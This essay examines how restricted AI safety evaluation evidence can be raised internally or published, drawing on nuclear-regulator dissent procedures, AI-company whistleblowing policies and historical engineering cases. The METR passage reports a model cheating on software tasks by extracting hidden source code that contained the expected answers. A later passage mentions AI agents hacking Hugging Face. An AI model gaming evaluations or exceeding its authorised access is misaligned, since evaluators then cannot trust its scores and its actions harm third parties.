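# Publishing safety findings when the evaluation data is restricted

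## What makes safety evidence restricted, and what publication requires

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human help. Company staff run many of these tests and outside organisations run others, but testers usually aren't allowed to publish everything they see. Engineers in weapons programmes and regulated industries have faced the same problem for much longer, because they may know that a device is unsafe only from classified or proprietary records.

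Suppose an evaluation scientist at an AI company has spent two weeks testing an unreleased model and believes it is dangerous. In forty transcripts, the model guides a tester through a laboratory step that amateurs normally fail. Her employer owns the transcripts, her contract forbids her to share them, and a few contain text that would help a malicious reader. Her managers have read the same transcripts and think she is overreacting. She may break the law and cause harm if she publishes the transcripts, but if she publishes only her conclusion, outsiders can't check whether she or the company is right.

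### Finding, method and data

She knows a finding, a method, and the data behind them. The finding is the safety-relevant conclusion, here that the model gives meaningful help with a weapon. The method consists of the choice of tasks, the prompts, the scoring rule, and the comparison with people who worked without the model. The data is mostly transcripts and scores. She can often state the finding without releasing any of the data, but whether anyone should believe it depends on the method more than one might expect.

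In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR trusted none of these numbers. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The 11.3-hour figure alone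 would have badly misled readers, but they can understand the problem if they are also given the scoring rule, even without seeing a full transcript.

The parts of an evaluation also sit in different hands.

| Part | What it is | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Questions or exercises, with their answers | Whoever wrote the test: the developer, an outside evaluator or a specialist group |
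| Elicitation prompts and tools | Wording, software or extra training that draws out a capability | The testing team, and the developer where the work needs special access to the model |
| Transcripts | The model's outputs and sometimes its reasoning | The developer, and the outside team that ran the test |
| Scores | Results by task and in total | The testers and the developer; the public tends to get a summary |
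| Thresholds | The result that would count as dangerous, and why | The developer, which may publish the general level and keep the cut-off for a given test |

No one group sees everything, so each can disclose only what it holds. In a post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) described rules under which only the researchers on a given evaluation can see the model's outputs, while their colleagues know the model by an animal codename. METR shares its own tasks and methods more widely inside the organisation and eventually publishes much of that work. Some test sets have their own access controls. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of biology questions for checking what models refuse to answer, is meant for AI developers to use before release, and other biosecurity researchers need extra vetting to access part of it.

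Developers hold more safety evidence than anyone else. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators get little technical information, have days rather than weeks to work, and often get "black-box" access, meaning they can question the model and read its answers but cannot inspect its internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this access depends on the developer's discretion, and that outsiders rarely see internal evaluation results. Government institutes get somewhat more. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already give them many details of their evaluations. Companies also occasionally let outsiders work on site. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and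 collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI over six days to find out how its AI agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Developers' risk thresholds are only partly public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk. But Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) report in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that when a company summarises a test by outside experts, it almost never publishes the test protocol or its reasons for choosing the threshold. An insider may therefore be the only person able to point out that a model passed because of an oddly chosen threshold.

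### The grounds of restriction

"Confidential" covers at least five different things, with different owners and different penalties.

Government officials classify information by marking it as secret, after which unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. In the United States, the Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for disclosing national defence information, and the person who discloses it will very likely lose the security clearance their job depends on. In AI safety, classified material comes mainly from weapons expertise and intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments often classify data relevant to chemical and biological risk, particularly data on how state actors use AI.

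Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue for damages and for a court order to stop further disclosure, and American federal law also makes it a crime to take a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner. A company that shares a secret carelessly can lose the protection altogether, so it has a reason to restrict even readers it trusts. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks), Anthropic promises outside reviewers a nearly complete version of its risk reports. It reserves the right to withhold material if sharing it would endanger its legal claim to confidentiality, but expects this to be uncommon.

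Confidentiality agreements can restrict more information than trade secret law, because they can cover anything the parties name, whether or not it is valuable. Someone who breaches an agreement can face a claim for damages or a court order. An employee may also be dismissed, and an outside evaluator may lose access to the models it tests. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often license other firms' proprietary material for building and evaluating models, under agreements that forbid its disclosure. A developer that wanted to publish everything might therefore not be free to do so.

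Transcripts can contain personal data, such as users' conversations or testers' names. Organisations face the heaviest penalties, which in the European Union can be up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But an employee who copies users' conversations and posts them may become personally responsible for that data.

Unlike the other reasons for restricting evidence, hazard doesn't depend on an owner or an agreement. A result is hazardous if publishing it would help someone do harm, and that harm is the main consequence of a breach. Writers on biosecurity distinguish information hazards, where the text itself is useful to an attacker, from attention hazards, where it only shows attackers where to look. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle biology work, published its tasks and scores but left out the prompt for a task called "Screening Evasion".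 Methods can be hazardous too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that techniques for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system may be sensitive to share. Researchers can also face legal penalties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who risk inadvertently breaching national security law, or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, by running or publishing a study of whether AI helps people develop weapons. Many researchers test harmless stand-in tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, which makes the results easier to publish but harder to interpret.

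Several of these grounds can apply to the same document. One of the scientist's forty transcripts might reveal an unreleased model's abilities (trade secret), fall under her employment agreement (contract), name the tester (personal data) and contain a usable laboratory instruction (hazard). If a government laboratory supplied the question, part of the transcript might also be classified. Resolving one restriction does not remove the others. For example, cutting the laboratory instruction would not free her from her contract, and she still could not responsibly post the full transcript if her employer released her from it.

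Anthropic's policy separates the grounds in this way, listing legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redacting a public risk report. Outside reviewers can read most of the redacted material, but not the parts that a legal prohibition requires Anthropic to withhold. California's statute similarly lets a developer redact required publications to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The statute does not name contractual promises as a ground, and Martinez notes that it permits redaction only in published documents, which leaves developers unsure how to honour their agreements elsewhere.

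Neither list includes embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues say one risk of opening models to evaluators is that worrying model behaviour becomes public and damages the company's reputation. That explains why a company would want silence, but it is a poor reason for anyone else to agree to it. A company that wants to suppress criticism as such needs a different kind of contract term.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

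A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, forbids someone to reveal specified information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, whether or not the criticism reveals anything. If a former employee writes, "I left because I no longer trust the company's judgement on safety," she has probably disclosed no secret, so an ordinary NDA would probably not cover this statement, but a non-disparagement clause would. If she adds that the company skipped two planned tests before launch, and nobody outside knew that, the NDA applies as well. Staff of AI companies made non-disparagement clauses a public issue in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which asked companies to give them up where the criticism concerns risk.

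A company can protect confidential information without controlling everything outside reviewers publish. Anthropic, for example, prohibits the reviewers of its risk reports from disclosing confidential information but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Even without a non-disparagement clause, an NDA can let a company block publication of a conclusion that rests on confidential evidence. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR and OpenAI informally understood the review to be a check for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of it. But METR told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

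Opinions can also reveal confidential facts. METR's confidentiality policy discourages its staff from remarking that no laboratory is close to being able to do some task, because the remark reveals what they have seen. An evaluator that depends on companies for access may also withhold findings when no contract clause requires it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR disclosed that it had sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. That rule is reasonable, but METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced such decisions.

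### Permission, protection and checkability

Three tests apply to every route by which a restricted finding might reach the public.

The insider has *permission* when she may lawfully publish, either because no restriction covers what she wants to release or because everyone with the legal power to stop her has agreed.

*Protection* means that the law forbids an employer to punish an employee for publishing. An employee may be permitted to publish something and still lack protection. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that no statute or contract rules out, so an employee could lose her job over a critical essay that draws only on public sources and breaches no obligation.

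*Checkability* is whether readers can judge the claim for themselves. A report can be said to fail if it meets Anthropic's definition of "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

Safety findings can be checked to different degrees. The easiest to check are those whose tests anyone can rerun. When the public cannot see the evidence, a trusted outsider can inspect it instead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends that developers give hazardous details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the public report. Its checklist also includes much that a report can disclose without any hazardous text, such as the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards switched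 on during testing, the human comparison group, and the result that would have ruled the dangerous capability in or out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how far AI models help beginners with computer-based biology, reported aggregate results but left out operational detail, so readers can debate the finding but do not have enough information to repeat the experiment.

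A publication can pass one test and still fail another. METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post had OpenAI's permission, but readers cannot check the part that rests on scores OpenAI shared only with METR. The *Frontier Risk Report* depended less on permission, since the four companies had no right to approve the public text. Each could still redact its own non-public information, or leave the exercise silently before approving any of that information for release. METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the redactions matter. After an earlier evaluation, of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the public version lacked: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of the missing material affected the conclusions, but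 readers have to take that on trust.

A report protected by whistleblower law may never become public. California's 2025 statute shields certain employees who warn the state's Attorney General of a catastrophic danger, but the Legislature exempted their reports from the public-records law. Restricted information can also become public without permission. In 2018, Christopher Wylie, who had worked at the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, publicly revealed that it had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes him as one of the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements. His account gave investigators enough to open a series of federal inquiries.

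An insider who follows every restriction may have to claim less than she believes. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that when nobody outside can review the evidence, even in confidence, a scientific paper may include a claim as context but may not use it to support a verdict on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. They are mainly worried about companies that announce their models are safe, but their rule also covers claims that a model has crossed the threshold, so the scientist with forty transcripts would have to meet it.

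## Raising the finding inside the organisation

Inside her own company, the scientist with forty transcripts can show her evidence to colleagues who are allowed to read it, so she doesn't have to cut the hazardous passages or ask strangers to trust her. According to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, three-quarters of the people who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to settle the matter internally. But her managers have already read the transcripts and disagree with her. She needs someone who didn't make the decision to look at the evidence again, and a record that will still exist if that person also disagrees.

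### A formal dissent procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has an unusually detailed procedure for disagreements of this kind. An employee who objects to a draft document can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has adopted a position, the employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) under a directive that the NRC (2023) last rewrote in full three years ago.

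Employees and contractors can file an opinion. They can't do so anonymously, but a manager may submit it for someone who wants to stay unnamed. On the form, the filer states the agency's position, the objection to it, and the likely consequences if the position doesn't change, and rates the issue's urgency, complexity and safety significance. She must normally have discussed the issue with her managers first, and she can work on the filing during paid hours.

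A programme manager screens the filing and may try to broker a quick settlement. If that fails, a panel of three usually takes the case, with one member normally chosen from a list the filer supplies. The chair can't be the filer's boss or her boss's boss, and as far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position. The panel writes a summary of the issues and asks the filer to agree to it, which reduces the risk that reviewers will answer an easier question than the one she asked. Panel members can interview staff, read records and consult outside experts. Under the directive, they must disregard the filer's qualifications and possible motives.

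The panel only advises. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document, makes the decision and must explain it in writing. Employees can appeal to the agency's top operating official or, for some offices, to the commissioners, but contractors can't appeal. The appeal decision is final, and the filer must still do any work it requires of her.

While a case is open, only people who need the documents may see them. When it closes, the programme manager gathers the filing, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal into a case file, which the agency keeps for thirty years. The filer can ask for the file to be made public, with or without her name. Management decides whether to release it and what to redact. A member of the public can also request the file under the Freedom of Information Act, even if the filer wanted it kept private. Classified material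 stays in a separate system.

In October 2008, an employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) objected to how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling. Leeds (2008), in *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, appointed three reviewers the next month. The case was on appeal by July 2009, and the NRC (2010) released the papers on 1 June 2010, almost twenty months after the employee filed the objection. The NRC's file list includes a response to a freedom of information request and the nine-page dissent, so outsiders could then read the employee's full argument.

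That delay can make a dissent useless. After an emergency generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, the owner asked to keep the reactor running for up to 62 days with only one working generator. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how NRC staff filed DPOs against the agency's approval. The 2023 directive set a goal of 135 business days, or about six months, for a decision. At that pace, the 62 days would have ended long before anyone decided whether running on one generator was safe.

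In March 2026, the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026). Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that many disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that reviews would remain as thorough as before. Reviewers will now work on a dissent full time, and staff will use a new screening tool to rank dissents by their importance for safety.

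Thoroughness may not survive. The two pilots averaged 7.5 business days, but both concerned drafts, which the agency has not yet committed to. Under the 2023 rules, the filer alone could take ten business days to comment on the panel's summary. The screening tool's subject matter also worries me more than its speed.

Employees often file a dissent because they think managers have underrated a hazard, so whoever ranks the dissent may settle part of the dispute before a panel sees it.

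### The AI companies' policies

No AI developer has published anything as elaborate. The closest is OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a 13-page revision dated 12 January. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company, which could include an outside evaluator under contract.

OpenAI now separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that a model or product could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. In OpenAI's earlier *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the entry on AI safety covered only violations of law or policy, and a complaint about a launch decision went back to the team responsible for it.

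OpenAI encourages staff to discuss safety concerns in ordinary meetings first. They can also go at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, a reporting service that accepts anonymous messages. OpenAI promises that it can't use the line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter, and Compliance can send her questions through the line without learning her name. But if only four people have read the forty transcripts, a detailed report will still identify her.

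If she reports the model as dangerous, Compliance consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. Compliance can refer the matter to senior leadership, to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it can conclude that the appropriate people have already considered the question. Since her managers have read the transcripts, Compliance could close the case without anyone deciding whether she is right, whereas an NRC panel would have to address her argument.

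The deadlines differ too. For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally to give an update within thirty days. It promises someone who raises a safety concern only that it will tell them when the review has ended.

Under OpenAI's policy, staff may take concerns to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company, which promises not to retaliate. It makes no such general promise about disclosures to journalists or the public, and it lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. According to the policy's appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former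 employees from revealing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the new policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. OpenAI had told AIWI that the revision was under way before the recommendations arrived, so it's unclear how much the review influenced the changes.

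AIWI also found serious gaps in OpenAI's policy: no right of appeal, no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and no binding language that would let employees enforce the promise not to retaliate beyond what statutes already provide. California requires large developers to offer certain employees an anonymous internal channel and to provide monthly updates. OpenAI has the channel, but its policy does not commit the company to the updates. AIWI advises people with high-stakes concerns to see an independent lawyer before they report internally, partly because an American company's lawyers represent the company and some federal protections don't cover people who report only to their employer.

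Anthropic's published policy is narrower. As AIWI describes it, the "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy" covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service, which research partners and evaluation organisations also appear to be able to use. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes two channels for employees, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An Anthropic scientist who thinks the company skipped a test it had promised to run can report it under the noncompliance policy, but one who thinks the company ran every promised test and misread the results may have only the general forum.

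Other developers have published less. In January 2026, AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not released their whistleblowing policies. Google disagrees, at least in part. It counted its public code of conduct as a public whistleblowing policy in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, and also mentioned several internal policies.

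The survey belongs to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a comparison that predates both OpenAI's revision and Anthropic's publication. Four of the five companies that responded answered its detailed questions:

| Company | Concerns its policy covered | Anonymous reporting | Protection for reports outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal violations, breaches of its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, and pressure to suppress them | Yes, with technical safeguards | "Full" |
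| Anthropic | All of these, plus misleading statements about AI capabilities | Yes, with technical safeguards | "Full" |
| Google DeepMind | All of these, plus misleading statements about AI capabilities | Yes, with technical safeguards | "Full" |
| xAI | Legal violations | Yes, with no technical safeguards specified | Reports to a competent regulator |

Companies filled in these answers themselves, and the answers are probably too generous. The question about outside reports gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples of recipients. OpenAI chose "full" protection, but the only support it gave the Future of Life Institute was a clause on government agencies. Readers can catch this mismatch because OpenAI's policy is public, but they can't check xAI's answers in the same way. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over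 its campaign for publication.

### Professional codes and the BART engineers

An employee whose company has no adequate procedure might turn to her profession's code of ethics. Three American organisations have relevant codes with different requirements: the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

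| Code | Public safety | Confidentiality | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount" | Reveal nothing without the client's or employer's consent, unless the law or the code authorises or requires it | When overruled in a way that endangers life or property, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority |
| IEEE (2020) | Hold public safety paramount and "disclose promptly" factors that might endanger the public or the environment | No general duty to keep an employer's secrets | None |
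| ACM (2018) | Report signs of system risks that might result in harm | Keep confidences unless they are evidence of a breach of law, organisational rules or the code, and then disclose them only to appropriate authorities | Assess the situation carefully; if leaders don't act, whistleblowing may be necessary |

In a 1990 opinion, the National Society of Professional Engineers' Board of Ethical Review discussed an engineer whom a landlord's lawyer had hired during a dispute with tenants. The engineer found structural defects that threatened the tenants' lives, but kept them confidential when the lawyer told him to. The board concluded that he had acted unethically, because the danger outweighed the duty of confidence. It expected him to warn the tenants and the public authorities of the danger, which he could have done without publishing his whole file.

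A scientist at an AI company would find that opinion harder to apply. A city building inspector can examine a cracked wall, but an official warned about an unreleased model may have no power to test it. The ACM code fits her profession best, but it allows her to disclose confidential evidence only when that evidence reveals a violation. If the model is dangerous and her company has broken no rule, she would have to argue that releasing it violates the code's own duty to avoid harm.

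Codes also bind engineers but not their employers, as three engineers at the Bay Area Rapid Transit district (BART) discovered. In 1971, BART was preparing to open a rail network in and around San Francisco with computer-controlled trains. Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder worried about how the contractor was developing and testing the control system. They raised this with managers over several months without success, so they went to members of BART's board of directors. One director, Daniel Helix, took up their case, and their criticisms soon reached the newspapers. When managers asked who was responsible, the engineers denied their involvement. The board voted 10 to 2 to support management, and BART dismissed all three engineers in March 1972.

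BART opened that September. Three weeks later, a train failed to slow down at Fremont station and ran off the end of the track, injuring several people. A faulty component had turned a command to slow down into a command to speed up. The engineers had warned that BART was not testing the control system properly. They had not predicted this fault, but the crash made their warning much more credible.

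The three engineers sued for $875,000. In January 1975, the IEEE, which was not a party to the case, filed a friend-of-the-court brief. It asked the court to recognise an implied duty to protect public safety in every engineer's employment contract, so that an employer who dismissed an engineer substantially for doing so would breach the contract. The court never ruled on this argument. The engineers settled soon afterwards for $75,000, before legal fees, partly because their early denials to managers would have hurt them at trial.

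In 1978, the IEEE gave the three an award for service in the public interest. A professional body can also argue for a legal principle, investigate a member's complaint, and tell future employers that she behaved well. It can't order a company to reinstate her or hand over documents. When the evidence is restricted, even an investigation is difficult, because the body must rely on the employer's cooperation or on papers that the member may have no right to share.

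### Two theories of when to go outside

The BART engineers went to their managers and then to the board, almost exactly the route that the philosopher Richard De George later recommended. He developed his criteria in the early 1980s while writing about Ford engineers and the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision.

De George holds that going public is *permissible* under three conditions. The company's product or policy must threaten serious harm to the public or to employees. The employee must have reported the threat to her immediate superior. If that failed, she must have exhausted the company's internal procedures, going as far as the board where possible. Going public becomes *obligatory* only if she also has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and has good reason to believe that going public will bring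 about the necessary change at a risk worth taking.

Restricted evidence makes the fourth condition ambiguous. The forty transcripts might convince an impartial observer who read them, but the scientist can't lawfully show them to one. If the condition concerns only the quality of the evidence, she may still have a duty to speak. But De George wants to avoid asking people to ruin their careers for a warning that nobody will believe, and on that reasoning she has no duty unless someone outside can see the transcripts. This result is uncomfortable because a company could then relieve its staff of the obligation to warn the public by keeping its evidence secret.

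Michael Davis, another philosopher, rejected this approach in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996). He pointed out that many admired whistleblowers had little hope of preventing harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, gave his evidence to investigators after it had exploded. Davis argued that whistleblowers are mainly trying to avoid complicity in wrongdoing. On his account, an employee must reveal what she knows when:

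- she learned it through her work for an organisation she voluntarily belongs to;
- she believes that this organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent; and
- she is justified in both beliefs, and both are true.

Davis doesn't require documents that would convince an outsider, so secrecy doesn't remove the evaluator's duty. He also allows her to reveal what she knows to a suitable representative of the public, and a regulator with access to the evidence could fill that role. Her duty depends heavily on her job, because her work contributes to the model's release if the company cites her evaluation to justify it. A colleague in another department who happened to read the transcripts would have no such duty, even if he knew just as much.

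Davis's theory has a weakness in cases like hers because it depends on wrongdoing, and her managers may honestly believe that the model is safe. If they are merely mistaken, it is hard to call the release serious moral wrongdoing, although the harm could be just as bad. De George's first condition concerns the harm, so it handles honest disagreement better. Davis also requires her beliefs to be true, which she can't easily check when only people inside the company can examine the evidence. Both theories therefore give her a strong reason to have an independent person read the transcripts before she does anything else.

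### Two weapons laboratories

Roy Woodruff had evidence, expertise and seniority, but he couldn't get a correction past his director at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Woodruff was the associate director in charge of the laboratory's weapons work, including the X-ray laser, a proposed device that would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams capable of destroying Soviet missiles. The X-ray laser was among the most exciting ideas in the missile defence programme that President Reagan had announced in March 1983.

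In December 1983, Edward Teller, the laboratory's co-founder, wrote to the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the X-ray laser was entering its "engineering phase". Woodruff thought this was badly wrong, since his scientists were still trying to establish the basic physics. He drafted a classified letter to correct it, but Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, refused to send it. A year later, Teller wrote to other senior officials, including the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, about a far more powerful version of the laser. He suggested that one device the size of a desk might be able to shoot down the entire Soviet force of land-based missiles. Woodruff drafted a second correction, which Batzel also held back.

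Keyworth and Nitze could lawfully read classified letters, and Teller was sending them, so secrecy didn't cause this failure. Teller's reputation let him write to whomever he liked, but Woodruff believed that a correction from the laboratory needed his director's approval. The NRC's procedure would have helped him, because an employee can send a differing professional opinion (DPO) to the programme manager without her boss's permission.

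Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 but stayed at the laboratory, where he complained that managers had punished him with a lesser job. He filed a formal grievance in 1987. That October, almost four years after the first letter, newspapers reported on the dispute and on the letters that Batzel had refused to send. The public learned for the first time that the official responsible for the X-ray laser had disputed Teller's account of it.

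In June 1988, Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, published *Accuracy of Statements Concerning DOE's X-Ray Laser Research Program*. Auditors could compare the competing letters, but the public still couldn't examine the classified test results. Later events supported Woodruff's caution. Livermore never produced an X-ray laser weapon, and the government abandoned the effort within a few years.

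Robert Peurifoy had more success at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, but he had to wait much longer. He took charge of weapon development there in 1973 and concluded that many older bombs and warheads weren't safe enough in an accident. A fire or a plane crash could damage a weapon's wiring in ways its designers hadn't foreseen, and stray electricity might then reach the detonators. The chance was small, but the Air Force kept some of these weapons on fuelled aircraft ready to take off.

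Sandia's engineers had already developed a remedy, a system that places the critical electrical parts behind a barrier. A "strong link" lets the arming signal through only if it receives a distinctive pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce. In a fire, a "weak link" fails before the strong link does, which leaves the weapon unable to detonate. The system was fairly easy to put into new weapons, but Peurifoy also wanted the government to add it to the old ones or retire them.

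In November 1974, at Peurifoy's urging, his superior Glenn Fowler made this case in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission. Officials commissioned studies, and the military objected to spending money on old weapons when it wanted new ones. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon accidents, describes how Peurifoy kept pressing for the changes through official channels for the rest of his career. He became a vice president of Sandia, so dissent didn't ruin his career, but some of the weapons that worried him remained on alert throughout the 1980s.

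The press reported on the safety problems in the spring of 1990, and in June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the Air Force to remove one of the weapons in question, a short-range missile, from bombers on alert. The House Armed Services Committee also appointed three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the whole subject. All three could see classified evidence, and none worked for the officials who had resisted the changes.

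The Drell panel published its report that December, sixteen years after Fowler's letter. It told the public that accidental nuclear detonation was a greater risk for some warheads than the government had estimated, and it recommended the modern electrical safety system across the stockpile. It also criticised the Navy's new Trident II missile, whose warheads sat close to rocket fuel that could detonate in an accident. The panel left out the weapon designs and the calculations, but it gave readers the names of three qualified people who had seen them, their conclusions, and enough of the reasoning for other experts to argue about it.

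## Government review before publication

The Drell panel had the backing of a congressional committee. Someone who has worked with classified evidence and wants to publish without such backing usually has to show the government the text first. American agencies call this prepublication review, and the duty to submit to it can last for life.

Most people at AI companies have never taken on a duty to submit their writing for government review, because that duty normally starts with a signed agreement. The scientist with forty transcripts might sign one if she accepted a security clearance to help a government laboratory test her company's model. Reviewers could then ask to see her later articles on related subjects, even if she thought they drew only on her company's own tests.

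### The procedure

Anyone who receives a clearance signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement. The signer promises not to give classified information to unauthorised people, to ask an official when she isn't sure whether something is classified, and to hand over any money she earns from a breach. The form doesn't oblige her to submit every manuscript for review. A broader duty to submit writing comes from other agreements, including the CIA's secrecy agreement and Form 4414, which people sign before they see "sensitive compartmented information", mostly material about intelligence sources and methods. Form 4414 requires signers to submit any writing, including fiction, that contains or claims to contain such information, or that describes activities related to it.

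An author must submit the draft for review before any uncleared person sees it. The CIA applies this rule to sharing drafts with editors and co-authors, so an author can't use an outside colleague's feedback to improve her argument before submitting the draft.

The agency that gave a researcher access to restricted data reads her draft before publication. The CIA has a review board for this and the Defense Department has an office, and both may send passages to other agencies whose secrets could be involved. Under Form 4414, the agency is supposed to answer within thirty working days, but reviews of books often take far longer. Mark Fallon, a former naval investigator who wrote about the torture of prisoners after the September 11 attacks, waited more than seven months for the Defense Department's review, which made over a hundred deletions.

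Reviewers may delete only classified information from a former employee's writing. The CIA can also stop current employees from publishing text that would impair their work or interfere with the agency's functions. An author who objects to a deletion can offer a published source for the same fact or suggest vaguer wording. If that fails, she can appeal to a more senior official in the agency and then sue.

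Approval means only that reviewers found no secrets. They don't check whether a safety finding is correct, and they don't have to leave in enough detail for anyone else to check it, so an author may well have to publish a conclusion without the measurements that support it.

### What the courts decided

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969, published a spy novel, and then offered magazines an article about the agency. The CIA sued to make him submit his work for review before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the secrecy agreement he had signed. It reasoned that the government has to protect intelligence secrets and that Marchetti had accepted the restriction in return for access to them. But the court held that the First Amendment limits such agreements. The CIA could block only classified information that was not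 already public, and Marchetti kept the same right as anyone else to criticise the agency.

The court would not consider whether officials had classified a passage correctly. It relaxed that position three years later in a second case, this one about the book Marchetti later wrote with John Marks. The CIA had first demanded 339 deletions from the manuscript, then reduced them to 168. The publisher left blank spaces where the deleted passages had been, so readers could see how much was missing and where.

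Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst in Saigon, published *Decent Interval* in 1977 without submitting it for review. He accused the agency of botching the evacuation of the city and abandoning Vietnamese people who had worked for it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, six to three, in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). It did so without hearing oral argument and ordered him to give the government everything he had earned from the book, about $140,000.

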